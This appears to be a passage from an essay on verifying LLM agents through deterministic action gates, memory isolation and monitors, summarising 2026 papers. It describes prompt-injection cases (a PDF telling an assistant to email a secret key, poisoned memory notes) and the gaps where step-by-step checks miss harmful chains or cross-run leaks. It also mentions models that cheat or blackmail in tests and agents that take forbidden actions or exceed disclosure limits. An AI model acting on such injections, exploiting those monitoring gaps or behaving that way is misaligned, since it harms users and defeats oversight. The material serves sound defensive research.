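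The model's input space isn't small either, because it reads all the text so far, including its own output, before it picks the next token. This gives it a kind of memory, since it can write down an intermediate result, then read it at the next step and build on it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes a basic language model as stateless because it keeps nothing after turning an input into an output. An agent is the same model in a loop that lets it observe, act and accumulate a record of what happened. According to the paper, an agent can work out a new course of action once it's given a goal, while ordinary automation carries out a policy that a developer wrote beforehand.

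*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) breaks the loop into five steps. The agent collects an observation, retrieves relevant notes from its memory and proposes an action. A checker then validates the action, and a tool carries it out, which changes the surroundings and the memory.

A loop like this can make an adaptive system out of a model that never changes. Suppose a language model operates the cooling valve through the ten-bit interface from earlier, with the same four settings, and may also keep notes. One day a plumber connects the valve to a hot pipe by mistake, so that opening it heats the tank. A fixed table would continue to open the valve whenever the tank got hot. The model could notice from its notes that the temperature has risen after each of the last three openings, and close the valve. It now responds differently to a hot tank because its actions have different effects, which is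 the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for in an agent. Nobody has retrained the model or given it a fifth setting. (If one counts the notes as part of the input, the policy was the same all along, so the verdict again depends on where one draws the boundary.)

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that language models may be capable without being very agentic. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems this capable would pursue their goals ruthlessly, but current models mostly don't seem to. The post suggests this is because a model stores a vast number of small procedures, or circuits, which overlap in the same network, and selects and runs some of them at each step. The circuits have to be shallow because the network's fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it outputs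 a token. That token carries only about ten bits to the next step.

If this is right, making a model safe might mostly mean finding and removing the bad circuits. The author guesses that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough safety training could check nearly all of them. This applies the verification claim to the inside of a network. One computer checking a million circuits a second would take 32 years to check a quadrillion, and a thousand such computers would take 12 days. But the author calls the guess extremely speculative, and the post gives no method for listing the circuits.

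Several readers accepted the description but rejected the conclusions. One pointed out that tokens aren't the only channel between steps. Through attention, the later layers at each new position can use what earlier layers computed at previous positions, so a decision can influence later text without ever appearing in a token. Another reader noted that if every circuit were a single logic gate, one could combine the circuits into any program. A logic gate with two inputs has a four-row truth table, and it makes no sense to ask whether its aims are good. A third compared the circuits to the brain, where rather crude mechanisms produce each thought but the thoughts together achieve impressive things.

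These objections seem right to me as a matter of logic: shallow parts don't make a shallow whole.

The author partly concedes the point, writing that long chains of written reasoning allow far more sequential computation and may make the argument moot. The post's observations of behaviour are better evidence. The author finds that models tend to try one strategy after another, and that when they cheat or blackmail in tests, they do so opportunistically and not as part of a larger plan. These observations would be informative about present models even if the theory of circuits were wrong, but the behaviour could change with the next model.

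### What a gate can guarantee

Even if nobody can verify the model, it may be possible to verify the narrow point where its decisions become actions. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, propose a gate with a finite list of action types. Their example is a research assistant with six: retrieve, read a document, summarise, write to memory, send an email and declassify. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, the gate, which is an ordinary program, allows or denies it, and another program carries out the allowed actions.

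They prove that if the gate's program is correct and every action has to pass through it, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is missing from the list or that the gate denies. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a PDF, telling the assistant to email a secret key to a stranger. The assistant may be fooled and propose the email, but the gate denies it because the key is labelled confidential and nobody has declassified it.

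This is close to true by definition, which is a strength because the proof needs no assumption about the model. The model could be stupid, hostile or far more intelligent than its users. But the output space isn't small even with six action types, because the body of an email can be any text. Bhattarai and Vu are clear that they guarantee authorization and not overall safety, so a user authorized to send emails can still send harmful ones.

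In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate whose rules are written in the proof language Lean. The gate allows an action only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no rule forbids it and no evidence is missing. The rules can also refer to earlier events. For example, an agent may cancel a flight only after looking up the flight's details, and may exchange an order only if the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. A computer-checked proof shows that every action the gate allows satisfies the logical meaning of the rules.

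They tested it with five language models of different sizes on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, using 45 rules for 43 tools. The models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the gate and none with it. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 70.9% with a gate that explained its refusals, which was not a significant difference.

The rules cover only the part of each company's written policy that a gate can enforce, so Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the agents had broken the written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 6.5% with it. The judge makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate, but they show how a system can break none of the formal rules and still do things its owner has prohibited. Strict rules can also block legitimate work. In a separate test with attackers,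 the gate let the agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system similar to the low-bandwidth overseer's sealed envelopes. Agents that keep notes between sessions can pick up malicious instructions from a web page and act on them weeks later. In this system, the agent can use its memory only through seven operations, and anything that came from outside appears as an opaque label. A user or a checking program must confirm the exact text on a screen to release the contents. The central theorem is that the agent behaves identically in any two runs where the user types the same things and the screen shows the same things, even if the hidden contents differ. This holds for any strategy the agent might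 follow, if the system labels sources correctly and the screen displays the text faithfully. It doesn't ensure that the person at the screen makes good decisions.

### Permitted steps and forbidden results

A gate that checks one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent is allowed to use all three tools, and the summary no longer looks like the document. *PerMIT* leaves a similar gap, because once a user confirms a value for a tool, it stays confirmed for that tool even if the other values change. If a user has confirmed a payment of $50 to a plumber and one of $5,000 to a builder, the agent could later pay the plumber $5,000 without asking.

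Several agents can also break a limit together even if each of them respects it individually. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000.

If $30,000 is left and both agents spend $20,000 at the same moment, each has followed the rules, but together they overspend by $10,000. In that 2026 paper, the solution is for both agents to submit their proposals to a third component that can see the whole budget.

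The other remedies also give the gate more information about what has already happened. In ChainCaps, every piece of data carries a list of the places it may go. When an agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to places on both lists, so a summary of a confidential document can't go anywhere the document couldn't. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports that checking single actions was the easy part of its experiments. When the developers removed the rules about how data moves between actions, the gate still judged single actions correctly but failed on harmful combinations. Most of the effort went into writing the rules.

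A proof can even cover sequences of any length if "safe" describes the state of the world at each moment, such as the tank's pressure being at level 14 or below. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind. As in the VNN-COMP problems about controllers, it is enough to show that the system starts in a safe state and that no allowed step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. The theorem requires that the gate's model of each action include every side effect, which is much easier to ensure for a database than for an email to a person. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that deciding whether sequences of arbitrary actions are safe runs into problems that no program can solve in general.

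Some violations don't show up in any single sequence, even if the gate remembers all of it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that arranges meetings and is allowed to reveal when its user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose it offers ten o'clock if the user's busy hour is an ordinary meeting, and eleven o'clock if it is a confidential job interview. The user is free at both times, so each offer is allowed on its own. But someone who knows how the assistant chooses times can tell from an offer of eleven o'clock that the user has an interview.

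Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this type, however intelligent it is. The rule is that two runs with the same free and busy hours must lead to the same offer. A single run can't break this rule, so flagging one that is acceptable by itself would be a false alarm. When nine language models judged the assistant's actions one by one, eight flagged nothing in 30 trials, and the ninth flagged an action in three. When the models saw both runs together, eight of the nine detected the leak every time.

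A monitor with a memory does help with violations that build up within a single run. In another of their experiments, an agent was supposed to limit the total amount it disclosed about a calendar, but it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose still let through 20 violations. A guard that kept a running total let through none and blocked no harmless runs.

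The theorem about pairs applies to monitors that watch a system in use. It doesn't apply to an inspector with a complete table, because the table contains every run. Suppose the assistant is memoryless and deterministic, and its calendar has ten slots, each of which is free, an ordinary meeting or a confidential interview. That gives 3^10 = 59,049 possible calendars. The inspector can run the assistant on all of them in a fraction of a second and group the results by which slots are free and which are busy, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 groups. If the offers within each group are identical, they reveal nothing about which busy slots are interviews.

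A real assistant that reads emails has far too many possible inputs for this. But its designers can remove the reasons from the calendar before passing it to the part that makes the offers. Pandey and colleagues mention this as a way to prevent the leak instead of detecting it. In the ten-slot example, that part would have only 1,024 possible inputs, and none of them would mention an interview. The offers may be less convenient, since the reasons might have helped in choosing a good time.
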